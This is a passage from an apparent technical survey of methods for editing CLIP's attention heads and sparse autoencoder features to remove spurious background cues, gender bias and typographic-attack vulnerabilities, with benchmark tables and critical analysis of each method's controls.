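Gandelsman and colleagues made the first repair of this kind in 2023. They read the sentences that TextSpan, their head-labelling algorithm, had chosen for each late head, wrote down each head's role by hand, and removed the direct contributions of all heads that they had labelled as geolocation or image location. Their text describes replacing those contributions with averages, although the caption of one results table mentions setting them to zero. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best of the five results. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds changed as follows:

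| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads removed, best of five attempts | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The best-known result is the rise in worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73% on ViT-L/14. Removing the location heads beat the control in all three models, even though the control used the best of five random selections of heads. But removing ten random heads can also raise worst-group accuracy by ten points, so choosing location heads may account for closer to 15 points of the gain on ViT-L/14 than 25.

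The accuracies of all four groups show whether the edit simply made one answer more likely. For ViT-L/14 they were:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |

Both mismatched groups improved and the matched groups hardly changed, so a general shift towards predicting "waterbird" or "landbird" cannot explain the result. This model's worst group is landbirds on water, the reverse of the duck-in-the-forest example.

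The results for ViT-H/14 were more mixed. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 71.0% to 87.9%, but waterbirds on land, the worst group there, gained only six points, and waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Some of this change looks like a shift towards predicting "landbird". Waterbirds on water also lost almost six points in ViT-B/16, as the invented example predicts.

### Later reruns

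Two later papers repeated the TextSpan repair as a baseline, and both found a smaller gain on ViT-L/14. Gentile and colleagues compared it with SITH, their weight-based method, and *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new method called Locate-Then-Correct.

| Source of the result | Worst group before | Worst group after | Gain in points | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
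| Gandelsman and colleagues | 47.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 | 84.2% |
| Gentile and colleagues | 47.9% | 68.0% | 20.1 | 81.8% |
| Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 61.8% | 17.3 | 78.5% |

Gentile and colleagues set the heads to zero because averages would have required image data, which their method doesn't use. This probably isn't the main reason the results differ, since Yeo and colleagues tried both zeros and averages in their own method and found no difference. The unedited models also start from different scores, perhaps because of the wording around the class names. Yeo and colleagues used "A photo of a [class]", while Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a {class}" as an example of their template.

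The most likely cause is that a person has to choose the heads. Some of the published lists for ViT-L/14 are easy to classify, such as the one for head 2 of layer 22, which includes "Urban park greenery", "Urban subway station" and "Tranquil boating on a lake". But the list for head 5 of layer 23 includes "Intertwined tree branches", "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow", which one reader might classify as location and another as natural objects. The list for head 4 of layer 22 combines a waterfront scene with dogs, toddlers and sports. Yeo and colleagues point out that evaluators may disagree over such lists.

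The smaller gain is also specific to ViT-L/14. On the other two models, Yeo and colleagues measured slightly larger gains than the original paper, 12.6 points against 11.9 for ViT-B/16 and 8.4 against 6.1 for ViT-H/14. The repair therefore replicates, but the gain on a given model can vary by several points between research groups.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Locate-Then-Correct compares CLIP's right and wrong answers instead of reading sentence lists. It uses only pictures from mismatched groups, where the background is associated with the wrong label. If CLIP gets such a picture right, the heads that recognise the bird must have outweighed the heads that respond to the background, and if CLIP gets it wrong, the reverse happened.

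1. For each mismatched picture, compute every head's contribution to the predicted class minus its contribution to the other class. Give 1 to the head with the largest difference and 0 to all others.
2. Average these scores separately over the wrongly and the correctly classified pictures. Each head now has two numbers, its share of "wins" among the errors and its share among the correct answers.
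3. Subtract the second share from the first. Heads with a clearly positive difference are spurious, and heads with a clearly negative one are target heads, which carry evidence about the bird. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of heads that won at least once.
4. Replace the output of each spurious head with its average.
5. Strengthen the evidence about the bird in the target heads, a step that Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection.

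The paper describes step 1 inconsistently, because a later formula measures contributions to the correct class. The reasoning works only for contributions to the predicted class, since a background head that causes an error contributes to the wrong class.

For step 5, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list the true visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Each difference gives a pair of phrases, and subtracting one phrase's text vector from the other's, then scaling to length 1, gives a direction u. The method changes the output z of a target head to

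z′ = z + (z · u) u

This doubles the component of z along u and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if u runs from "perching feet" to "webbed feet", the part of the head's output that distinguishes the two is doubled. The paper's example of a pair is "water background" and "land background", which would amplify the cue that the method is supposed to suppress. This may be a mistake, because the prompt is meant to elicit true differences.

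The method requires background labels as well as bird labels to identify the mismatched pictures. Yeo and colleagues took these labels from what they call the validation set, but its listed size of 4,795 pictures, 240 of them mismatched, matches that of the standard Waterbirds training set. They report that as little as 20% of the labels can be enough to find the best heads, though the amount depends on the model. They also tested a version in which CLIP predicts the background, so nobody has to label it.

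### What Locate-Then-Correct achieves on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with TextSpan and with two methods that edit whole vectors. Roboshot asks a language model for helpful and harmful concepts, then amplifies the first and removes the second from the final image vector. Ortho-Cali adjusts the text vectors so that they no longer distinguish between prompts that differ only in the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was:

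| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| Roboshot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Locate-Then-Correct, labelled backgrounds | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Locate-Then-Correct, guessed backgrounds | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% |

Locate-Then-Correct is the most reliable of these methods across model sizes. However, it beats Ortho-Cali by only one or two points on ViT-L/14, and on ViT-B/16 it does worse than both Ortho-Cali and TextSpan when it has to infer the backgrounds.

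The next comparison separates the two halves of the method, and it is the more important one for judging repair by removal:

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only remove the spurious heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Only inject knowledge into the target heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Inject knowledge into the whole image vector | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |

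Most of the gain comes from knowledge injection. On ViT-L/14, removal alone adds about seven points, less than half the gain the same paper reports for TextSpan. The contrast identifies only one spurious head in this model, whereas a person reading the TextSpan lists can mark every head whose list mentions a place. The contrast presumably misses other background heads because they are rarely the single largest contributor.

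Knowing which heads encode the bird helps. Injecting phrases into two target heads of ViT-L/14 gives 72.9%, while applying the same phrases to the whole vector barely changes CLIP's score. Using random heads makes the score far worse, but that control combines removal with injection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random removal.

The restriction to mismatched pictures matters for ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues computed the contrast over the full dataset, spurious heads were misclassified as target heads and strengthened, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. ViT-L/14 yielded the same heads either way, and ViT-H/14 lost two points. Results also vary with the phrases from the language model. Over three sets of phrases, ViT-H/14 averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the 71.3% in the main comparison is better than its average result.

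Editing the final image vector can give gains of similar size without locating any heads. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP ViT-B/32's vectors into 50 learned concepts. Removing the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

### Combining the edit with training

Locate-Then-Correct can also be applied after a classifier is trained. Just Train Twice (JTT) normally trains one classifier to find the pictures it gets wrong, then trains a second with extra weight on those pictures. Yeo and colleagues skipped the first round and used CLIP to guess which pictures were mismatched. They then trained a small two-layer classifier on CLIP's image vectors, repeating those pictures 90 to 100 times in the training data. At test time, they edited CLIP's attention heads and passed the resulting image vector to this classifier.

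| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the small classifier | 35.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| JTT | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Contrastive adapters, another training method | 83.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| JTT, then the head edit | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

The head edit adds 14 points to JTT on ViT-B/16, 8 on ViT-L/14 and about 3 on ViT-H/14, so it corrects something that weighted training missed. Average accuracy also rises, for example from 87.2% to 91.2% on ViT-B/16. The combination scores far higher than any edit without training, but *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports that retraining the last layer on group-balanced data can reach 92.9% on Waterbirds.

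### Background heads and link heads

A head that causes background errors need not be the one that recognises backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues tested this by having CLIP classify the background in the Waterbirds pictures instead of the bird, then listing the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B/16, the top head was not the one they had found with the wrong-versus-right contrast.

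When the researchers removed the background heads, CLIP became much worse at naming the background. When they instead removed the heads from the contrast, this ability declined much less, and CLIP could still handle prompts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean", which require recognizing both the bird class and the background. The researchers conclude that the contrast finds heads that associate the background with the bird class, rather than heads that represent only one of them.

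A separate test supports this reading. The researchers used a language model to caption the pictures, then measured how much each word contributed to the match between the caption and the output of a set of heads. Habitat words contributed strongly for the background heads, words about the bird contributed strongly for the target heads, and both kinds contributed for the contrast heads.

A head's value-output matrix can read "water" from the patches and write "waterbird" into the class token, which could create such a link, but the experiments don't test this mechanism. A head with a little redundant information about both bird and background might produce the same pattern, because removing the head would do little damage to either task.

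If the distinction holds, an engineer could remove the link and keep CLIP's ability to search for lakes and forests, whereas the TextSpan repair deletes heads that represent places in general. But removing only the link heads gave the smaller gain on ViT-L/14, so the more targeted edit may repair the model less completely.

Yeo and colleagues found no such distinction for gender, where the same heads identified gender and linked it to occupations. They suggest the difference arises because a background fills much of the picture, while gender is a property of the person. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* reports related evidence. Background patches matched the text for the spurious cue better than the object's own patches did in every Waterbirds group, while the reverse held on CelebA, a dataset of faces where gender is the cue.

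### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds has only two classes and artificial pictures. CounterAnimal is a harder test, with photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes in usual surroundings (polar bears on snow) and unusual ones (polar bears on grass). CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads that they had found on Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the unusual pictures:

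| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| TextSpan | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Ortho-Cali | 52.9% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Roboshot | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.1% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

The TextSpan repair lowers accuracy here by 3.6 points on ViT-L/14, although it raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by 17 points in the same paper. Places help distinguish between a thousand classes, and the deleted heads may also carry information unrelated to places. *Concept Regions Matter* found that some of CLIP's errors on animal photographs don't come from the background, so editing background heads could not correct them.

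Locate-Then-Correct is the only method that doesn't lose accuracy, but its gains are small (0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points). With 5,926 test pictures, an accuracy near 66% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the first two gains may well be due to chance. The method also needed extra information for this test, because knowledge injection works on pairs of classes. The researchers used the labelled pictures with usual surroundings to find the class that CLIP most often confused with each animal.

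They also report a gap in accuracy between usual and unusual pictures. For each model, this gap and the accuracy on unusual pictures add up to almost exactly the same total whatever the method (81.9% for ViT-L/14), so the gap must compare each edited model's accuracy on unusual pictures with the unedited model's accuracy on usual ones. It therefore adds no information to the reported accuracies. How much the edits reduce accuracy on usual pictures remains unknown, although the Waterbirds results give reason to expect some reduction.

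### Gender bias

For gender, Yeo and colleagues used GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures that show men and women in 177 occupations. They chose the heads on 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. CLIP had to pick between an occupation and one associated with the opposite gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. The bias score is the difference between its accuracy on men and on women, in percentage points. For the ten occupations where unedited CLIP was most biased, the scores were:

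| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| TextSpan | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, removal only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, complete | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

The complete method gives the lowest bias scores, but applying the same edits to random heads also cuts the bias sharply, and by more than removing the correct gender heads does. The ten occupations were selected as extreme cases, so almost any disturbance is likely to bring them closer to the average. The reported scores also do not rule out that the difference in accuracy shrank because the model got worse at recognising men.

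Averages over all occupations are less exposed to the selection problem. On these averages, the complete Locate-Then-Correct method lowers the bias from 16.3 to 9.4 on ViT-B/16, from 12.9 to 9.8 on ViT-L/14 and from 15.2 to 10.1 on ViT-H/14. Random heads give 12.2, 14.6 and 15.0, so they help only on the smallest model. Ortho-Cali does slightly better on the two larger models, with 9.2 and 9.4.

A test on FairFace, a set of face photographs, shows the effect of removal alone, because the task has no target classes and therefore no knowledge to inject. CLIP retrieved 1,000 faces for prompts such as "A photo of a evil person", and the researchers measured how far the results departed from an equal split between men and women. With the gender heads from GenderBias-VL removed, the skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8 on ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 on ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 on ViT-H/14. If the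 measure uses natural logarithms, the drop on ViT-B/16 means the majority gender's share fell from roughly 68% to 59%.

The TextSpan repair scored exactly the same on the two smaller models, which suggests that both methods found the same heads. The experiment is some of the better evidence for head removal, because the heads were identified using generated pictures of workers and the effect carried over to real faces and a different task. The repair doesn't need group labels here either, because CLIP predicts gender with 99% accuracy.

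### Editing directions inside a head

SITH labels each channel of a head separately, so an edit can leave most of the head intact. For Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the concepts for each of the 4,096 late channels of ViT-L/14 relate to background or location. They then set the singular value σ of every channel scoring 3 or more to zero, which removes the channel's output.

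| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Equal number of random channels, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH channels set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The gain over random edits is 25.5 points, which is strong evidence that the chosen channels matter. The selection used no Waterbirds pictures and no labels. A language model applied a fixed rule to the lists in place of a human reader, though someone still had to know that the background was the problem.

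The evidence that channels are better than heads is much weaker. SITH leads the TextSpan rerun by 2.6 points. If the worst group is still landbirds on water, the standard error of each score is about one point, so the lead is probably more than sampling noise. But the original TextSpan repair scored higher than SITH, at 72.9%, on the same type of model, and published results for TextSpan on this model differ by as much as 11 points.

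Gandelsman and colleagues changed only what the heads add directly to the final vector, while SITH edits the weights, which also changes what later layers receive. Part of SITH's effect may therefore come from those layers rather than from its finer choice of what to delete.

### Unsafe content

Gentile and colleagues used the same approach to make CLIP less likely to retrieve violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images and captions. GPT-5-mini rated the channels against seven categories of unsafe content. The researchers then set the singular value to zero for channels that scored 4 or 5, and to −1 for those that scored 3. Setting it to −1 reverses what the channel writes and is meant to push the image vector away from unsafe content. Reversing the weaker matches while only deleting the stronger ones is an odd choice.

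The test set, ViSU, pairs safe pictures and captions with unsafe versions. Whether or not the query is safe, the model should return the matching safe item from a pool that contains both kinds. The scores give the share of queries for which that item was among the first ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers trained for this purpose:

| Query | Unchanged CLIP | SITH | Safe-CLIP |
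|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe text | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

Gentile and colleagues describe this as improved retrieval, particularly for unsafe queries. The improvement is 0.2 points for text and 1.5 for images, while Safe-CLIP scores 17 and 22 points higher than the edited model. The comparison isn't exact, because Safe-CLIP started from OpenAI's CLIP and the edited model from OpenCLIP, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. SITH keeps more accuracy on safe queries than Safe-CLIP, as expected from an edit that changes little.

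Part of the explanation may be that SITH edits only the image encoder. An unsafe text query passes through an unedited text encoder, so its vector still points towards unsafe content. CLIP's late heads also represent backgrounds in channels with recognisable names, but it is less certain that they represent violence or harassment this way. Even if a channel's list of concepts mentions violence or harassment, that doesn't prove the channel controls them.

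### Removing heads by their effect on retrieval

An engineer can also choose heads without naming them. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched off each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP ViT-B in turn and measured how well the model found the picture for a given caption. To switch off a head, they reduced its attention to image patches to a tenth and rescaled the weights, so that it attended mostly to the class token. They scored the model by mean recall, which is the average of three figures: the shares of captions whose picture ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten.

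The best single removal raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. This was the best of 144 attempts on one validation set, so luck probably contributed. A better test is switching off every head whose individual removal had helped, which raised mean recall on separate test images from 81.1% to 82.6%.

Lin and colleagues then searched for the best combination of heads, using about 1,000 captioned pictures. One version of the search tried many combinations and kept the most successful, while the other learned a strength for each head by gradient descent. Good combinations switched off 30% to 40% of the heads. On the standard COCO test set, mean recall for finding pictures by caption rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points across three sizes of English-language CLIP. The largest gain overall was 11.1 points, for finding captions with the largest Chinese model.

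These results are another reason to compare every repair with random removals. Removing some of CLIP's heads improves performance even on ordinary tasks with no known spurious cue. This may also explain why removing random heads could raise accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by ten points in the original TextSpan experiment.

The heads that Lin and colleagues removed had been helping the model with some kinds of pictures. On a benchmark of varied pictures, their edits raised the share of captions for which the model ranked the right picture first from 74.8% to about 77.5% for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to about 14.5% for pictures of code, calculations and text. For code alone, it fell from 27.7% to 20.3% with one version of the search. The search had used only natural photographs, so its score could not have shown this loss. A list naming what each head responds to might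 have revealed the risk. TextSpan found a head in ViT-L/14 that responds to single letters, and an engineer who saw such a head marked for removal would have reason to test the model on text first.

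## Repairing a model by changing sparse features

Lowering a sparse feature's activation removes a concept regardless of which component added it, whereas deleting an attention head removes only what that head added. However, the edit applies at only one layer, so later layers can add the concept back.

### The procedure

The engineer needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the output of one layer. For each image, the edit then works as follows:

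1. Run the model up to that layer and take the vector h of each token.
2. Encode h to get the feature activations z.
3. Change the activations of the chosen features to new values z′. A value of zero removes a feature, and a multiple above 1 strengthens it.
4. Decode z′ into a vector.
5. Put the result in place of h and run the remaining layers.

After step 4, as with SpLiCE, the engineer can pass on the decoded vector alone or keep what the dictionary missed. Keeping it means adding back the error e = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the unedited reconstruction:

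h′ = ĥ(z′) + e = h + Σⱼ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j. With the error included, an edit that changes no features leaves the model exactly as it was.

Suppose a mug carries a note with the word "tiger", and the three coordinates of h = (0.6, 0.9, 0.2) represent the mug's shape, the written word and the glaze. The SAE has features for the first two and reconstructs h as (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the error is (0, 0.1, 0.2). Setting the word feature to zero gives (0.6, 0, 0), which loses the glaze. Adding the error back gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), which restores the glaze but also a trace of the word.

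On real images, leaving out the error can cost far more than the edit gains. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measured zero-shot accuracy after changing the final class token of CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Class token | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.1% | 51.8% | 56.6% |
| Replaced by its reconstruction | 58.2% | 48.1% | 36.3% |
| Replaced by a reconstruction with amplified features | 62.7% | 49.4% | 39.5% |
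| Original, plus the change due to amplification | 64.5% | 52.7% | 58.1% |

The second row contains no deliberate edit, yet accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet falls by 20 points.

### Choosing the layer, features and strength

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested edits at each of the 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, which they number from 0 to 11. Their SAEs have 49,152 features. To find the features for a cue, they compare pictures with and without it and select

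F = { j : average zⱼ with the cue > average zⱼ without it + τ }

They then set every feature in F to zero. They chose the threshold τ on validation images, either to get the best overall and worst-group accuracy (the strict rule) or to help the worst group while accepting losses of up to 4% in other groups (the relaxed rule). The cue was the background on Waterbirds and blond hair on CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender.

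| Worst-group accuracy at the best layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 22.4% | 77.8% |
| SAE features removed, strict rule | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| SAE features removed, relaxed rule | 36.6% | 86.7% |
| Original neurons removed, relaxed rule | 22.4% | 80.6% |

The strict gains are tiny. The percentages are consistent with worst groups of 642 and 180 pictures, so the gains amount to 14 more correct pictures on Waterbirds and 6 on CelebA. These are also the best results among 12 layers and several SAEs. The main results table lists the 24.6% alongside an overall accuracy of 72.0%, but the 72.0% comes from a different SAE. The SAE that reached 24.6% scored 69.0% overall, barely above the unchanged model's 68.8%. The relaxed gain on Waterbirds, 91 pictures, is much harder to attribute to chance.

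Under the relaxed rule, the results depended heavily on the choice of layer. With one type of SAE, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 11 to 14 points at layers 3, 5 and 6, but by less than 2 points at any of the last three layers. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easiest to isolate before later layers mix them with other information, while small details such as hair are easier to isolate in later layers. Removing late attention heads repaired Waterbirds errors in other CLIP models, so late layers can be suitable for repair, but these SAEs may lack a clean background feature there.

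A drawback of middle layers is that their features are harder for people to name. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated SAE features as easier to interpret than neurons at every layer, but ratings were lower in the middle layers than at either end. Some middle-layer features represented concepts such as the narrow space between two objects.

Editing a poorly chosen layer often has no effect. Under the strict rule, the edit left Waterbirds accuracy unchanged to the second decimal in 6 of the 12 layers. Editing several layers at once can change the model too much, because the disturbances build up. When Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified features in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.0% to 68.1%. Amplifying them in the last two layers gave 65.7%, and in the last three 59.4%, which is lower than the unedited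 model's accuracy.

If the threshold τ for selecting features is too high, the set is empty or misses most of the cue, and the errors remain. If τ is too low, the set includes features that only tend to accompany the cue, such as "webbed feet" in pictures of water, and accuracy falls in groups that the model had classified accurately.

A random control can also be too easy to beat. When Joseph and colleagues removed random features for comparison, accuracy usually stayed exactly at the baseline. This suggests that they kept the reconstruction error and that most of the random features were already inactive, as expected when only a few hundred of the 49,152 features are active on a typical patch.

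The researchers tested each feature's strength by setting one feature at a time to a fixed value on all patches and recording how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, so a feature that moves all the probability onto one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n words scores about 1/n. At a value of 150, above which the probabilities stopped changing, a "dragon" feature moved all the probability onto "dragon", while an "apache" feature divided it among words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". Only 1,322 of the 12,000 last-layer features they tested scored above 0.10.

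Some of the other features had almost no effect, and others spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. The vocabulary may have lacked the right word for these features, or the extreme setting may have produced vectors unlike any that CLIP normally computes. A response spread this widely is therefore a sign that the strength is too high, though the feature itself may also be unsuitable.

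### Typographic attacks

CLIP recognizes text in images, so writing "Goose" across a photograph of a cat may cause it to classify the picture as a goose. Such typographic attacks are convenient for studying repairs because adding text to any picture creates a matched pair that differs only in that text. Background cues are harder to isolate because backgrounds in natural photographs rarely change without something else changing too.

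Joseph and colleagues made these pairs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and applied their selection rule at CLIP's last layer with τ = 1. The rule can miss text features that were weak in the test pictures, so they also added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already selected. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them all to zero lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

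The main comparison is with Defense-Prefix, a method by Azuma and Matsui that trains an extra token to place before the class name in the text prompt. It leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an engineer can use both defences together. Accuracy at naming the object on three attack benchmarks was:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
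| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three benchmarks. RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures of artificial and real attacks, while PAINT (110 pictures) and the Materzyńska set (171) show everyday objects with sticky notes. On the Materzyńska set, the SAE edit gains 25 points, far more than chance could explain. The paper's claim to beat the previous best method depends on PAINT, where the edit leads Defense-Prefix by one point, or about one photograph, so the two defences seem to perform about equally well on this model. Combining them clearly helps only on the Materzyńska set.

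### Dictionaries that locate the heads that read

Liu and colleagues use dictionaries to find the attention heads that respond to text, then edit those heads instead of the features. An ordinary SAE feature can combine the outputs of several heads, which makes it hard to assign to a single head. Liu and colleagues therefore give each head its own encoder, so that every feature belongs to exactly one head. A shared decoder uses the features from all the heads to predict what the attention layer adds to the token. They train these dictionaries on unlabelled ImageNet images, for the last fifth of the layers.

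They have two ways to score a head. The clarity score takes the pictures that activate a feature most and averages the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors. A feature for Siamese cats gets a high score because its pictures look alike. A text feature gets a low one, because its pictures may include a book cover, a bottle label and a watermark. The text attribution score uses pictures with words added along one edge:

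score = A_text / (A_text + A_rest)

Here A_text is the average amount by which more attention to a text patch would strengthen the feature, counting only positive effects. A_rest is the same average for the other patches. Both scores are averages over a head's features. A head counts as a text head if its clarity is more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer, or if its text attribution is above a threshold that the researchers tuned on artificial attacks.

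In the selected heads, the edit moves all of the class token's attention from the image patches to the class token itself, so these heads pass it no new information from the image. The researchers also tested a gated version, which edits a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images.

They tested five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The fourth benchmark contains ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing model had added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text. Average accuracy over the five models was:

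| Method | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 76.2% |

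The largest gain is on ViT-H/14, where accuracy on the Materzyńska set rises by 46.9 points to 86.2%. On ViT-B/16, the clarity method is within two points of Defense-Prefix on the sticky-note and RTA-100 benchmarks, so most of its advantage is on the larger models. On ViT-bigG/14, for instance, the clarity method reaches 83.1% on the Materzyńska set, compared with 50.0% for Defense-Prefix.

The abstract reports a loss of up to 1% on clean pictures. That matches the averages, but ViT-bigG/14 loses 3.3 points with clarity selection. Gating reduces this loss to 0.4 points but provides somewhat less protection.

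As a control, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each the same size as the clarity selection. On the edited ImageNet pictures, their average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. The clarity selection gained between 12.8 and 23.3 points and beat the best random set on every model, although on ViT-bigG/14 its lead was only 0.2 points.

The controls support the choice of heads, but they don't show that finding those heads requires a dictionary. Liu and colleagues compared each ranking of heads with the benefit of suppressing each head alone. A direct gradient measure with no dictionary had a rank correlation of 0.65 on ViT-B/16 and 0.40 on ViT-H/14, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for the dictionary-based text attribution score and 0.71 and 0.40 for clarity. The researchers acknowledge that simpler rankings do as well if defence is the only goal.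 The advantage of the head-specific dictionary is that it makes clarity selection effective, and clarity selection needs no artificial text. With an ordinary dictionary, clarity selection worked much worse.

The label "text head" is also slightly imprecise. On ViT-B/16, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking as real words, so the heads respond to the look of writing even when it is unreadable. A blank border gave a similarly useful ranking on that model, which suggests that some of the heads respond to borders. Suppressing the text heads presumably also makes CLIP worse at reading signs and labels when a user wants it to, a drawback that the researchers left for future work.

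The benefit was much smaller in models that combine an image encoder with a language model. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit raised accuracy on questions about the easiest attacked pictures from 50.7% to 51.7%, while suppressing random heads instead raised it to 51.8%. The edit had almost no effect in the InternVL3.5 models.

### The residual replacement model

The selection rules described so far require a set of pictures with a known cue. The residual replacement model starts from a single prediction and traces the features behind it through every layer, which can reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test. It uses an SAE to split each layer's output into features, which become points in a graph with links between neighbouring layers. The reconstruction error at each layer is also a point in the graph.

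The strength of a link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − typical value of u)

The first two factors are gradients, and the typical value is the median over the dataset. To build a circuit, the method picks the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. It adds up effects over all patches, since a full map of patch-to-patch links would be too large to read. The links include the effects of both attention and feed-forward networks but don't separate the two.

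The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. They set every feature outside the circuit to its median and measured how much of the class score remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, full search | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, basic search | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
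| Features, full search | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The full search uses links to features already in the circuit and corrects for noise in the gradients, with the correction contributing most of the improvement. To check the links, the researchers removed a layer's circuit features and found that later features in the circuit weakened by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The links are therefore informative, though many features evidently affect each other to some degree.

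For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in a ViT-B/16 contains features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9. The circuit for a freight car leads from "graffiti", "container" and "wheel" features to a "freight car" feature in layer 10. Wheels are part of a freight car, but graffiti is a spurious cue that often appears on freight cars in ImageNet.

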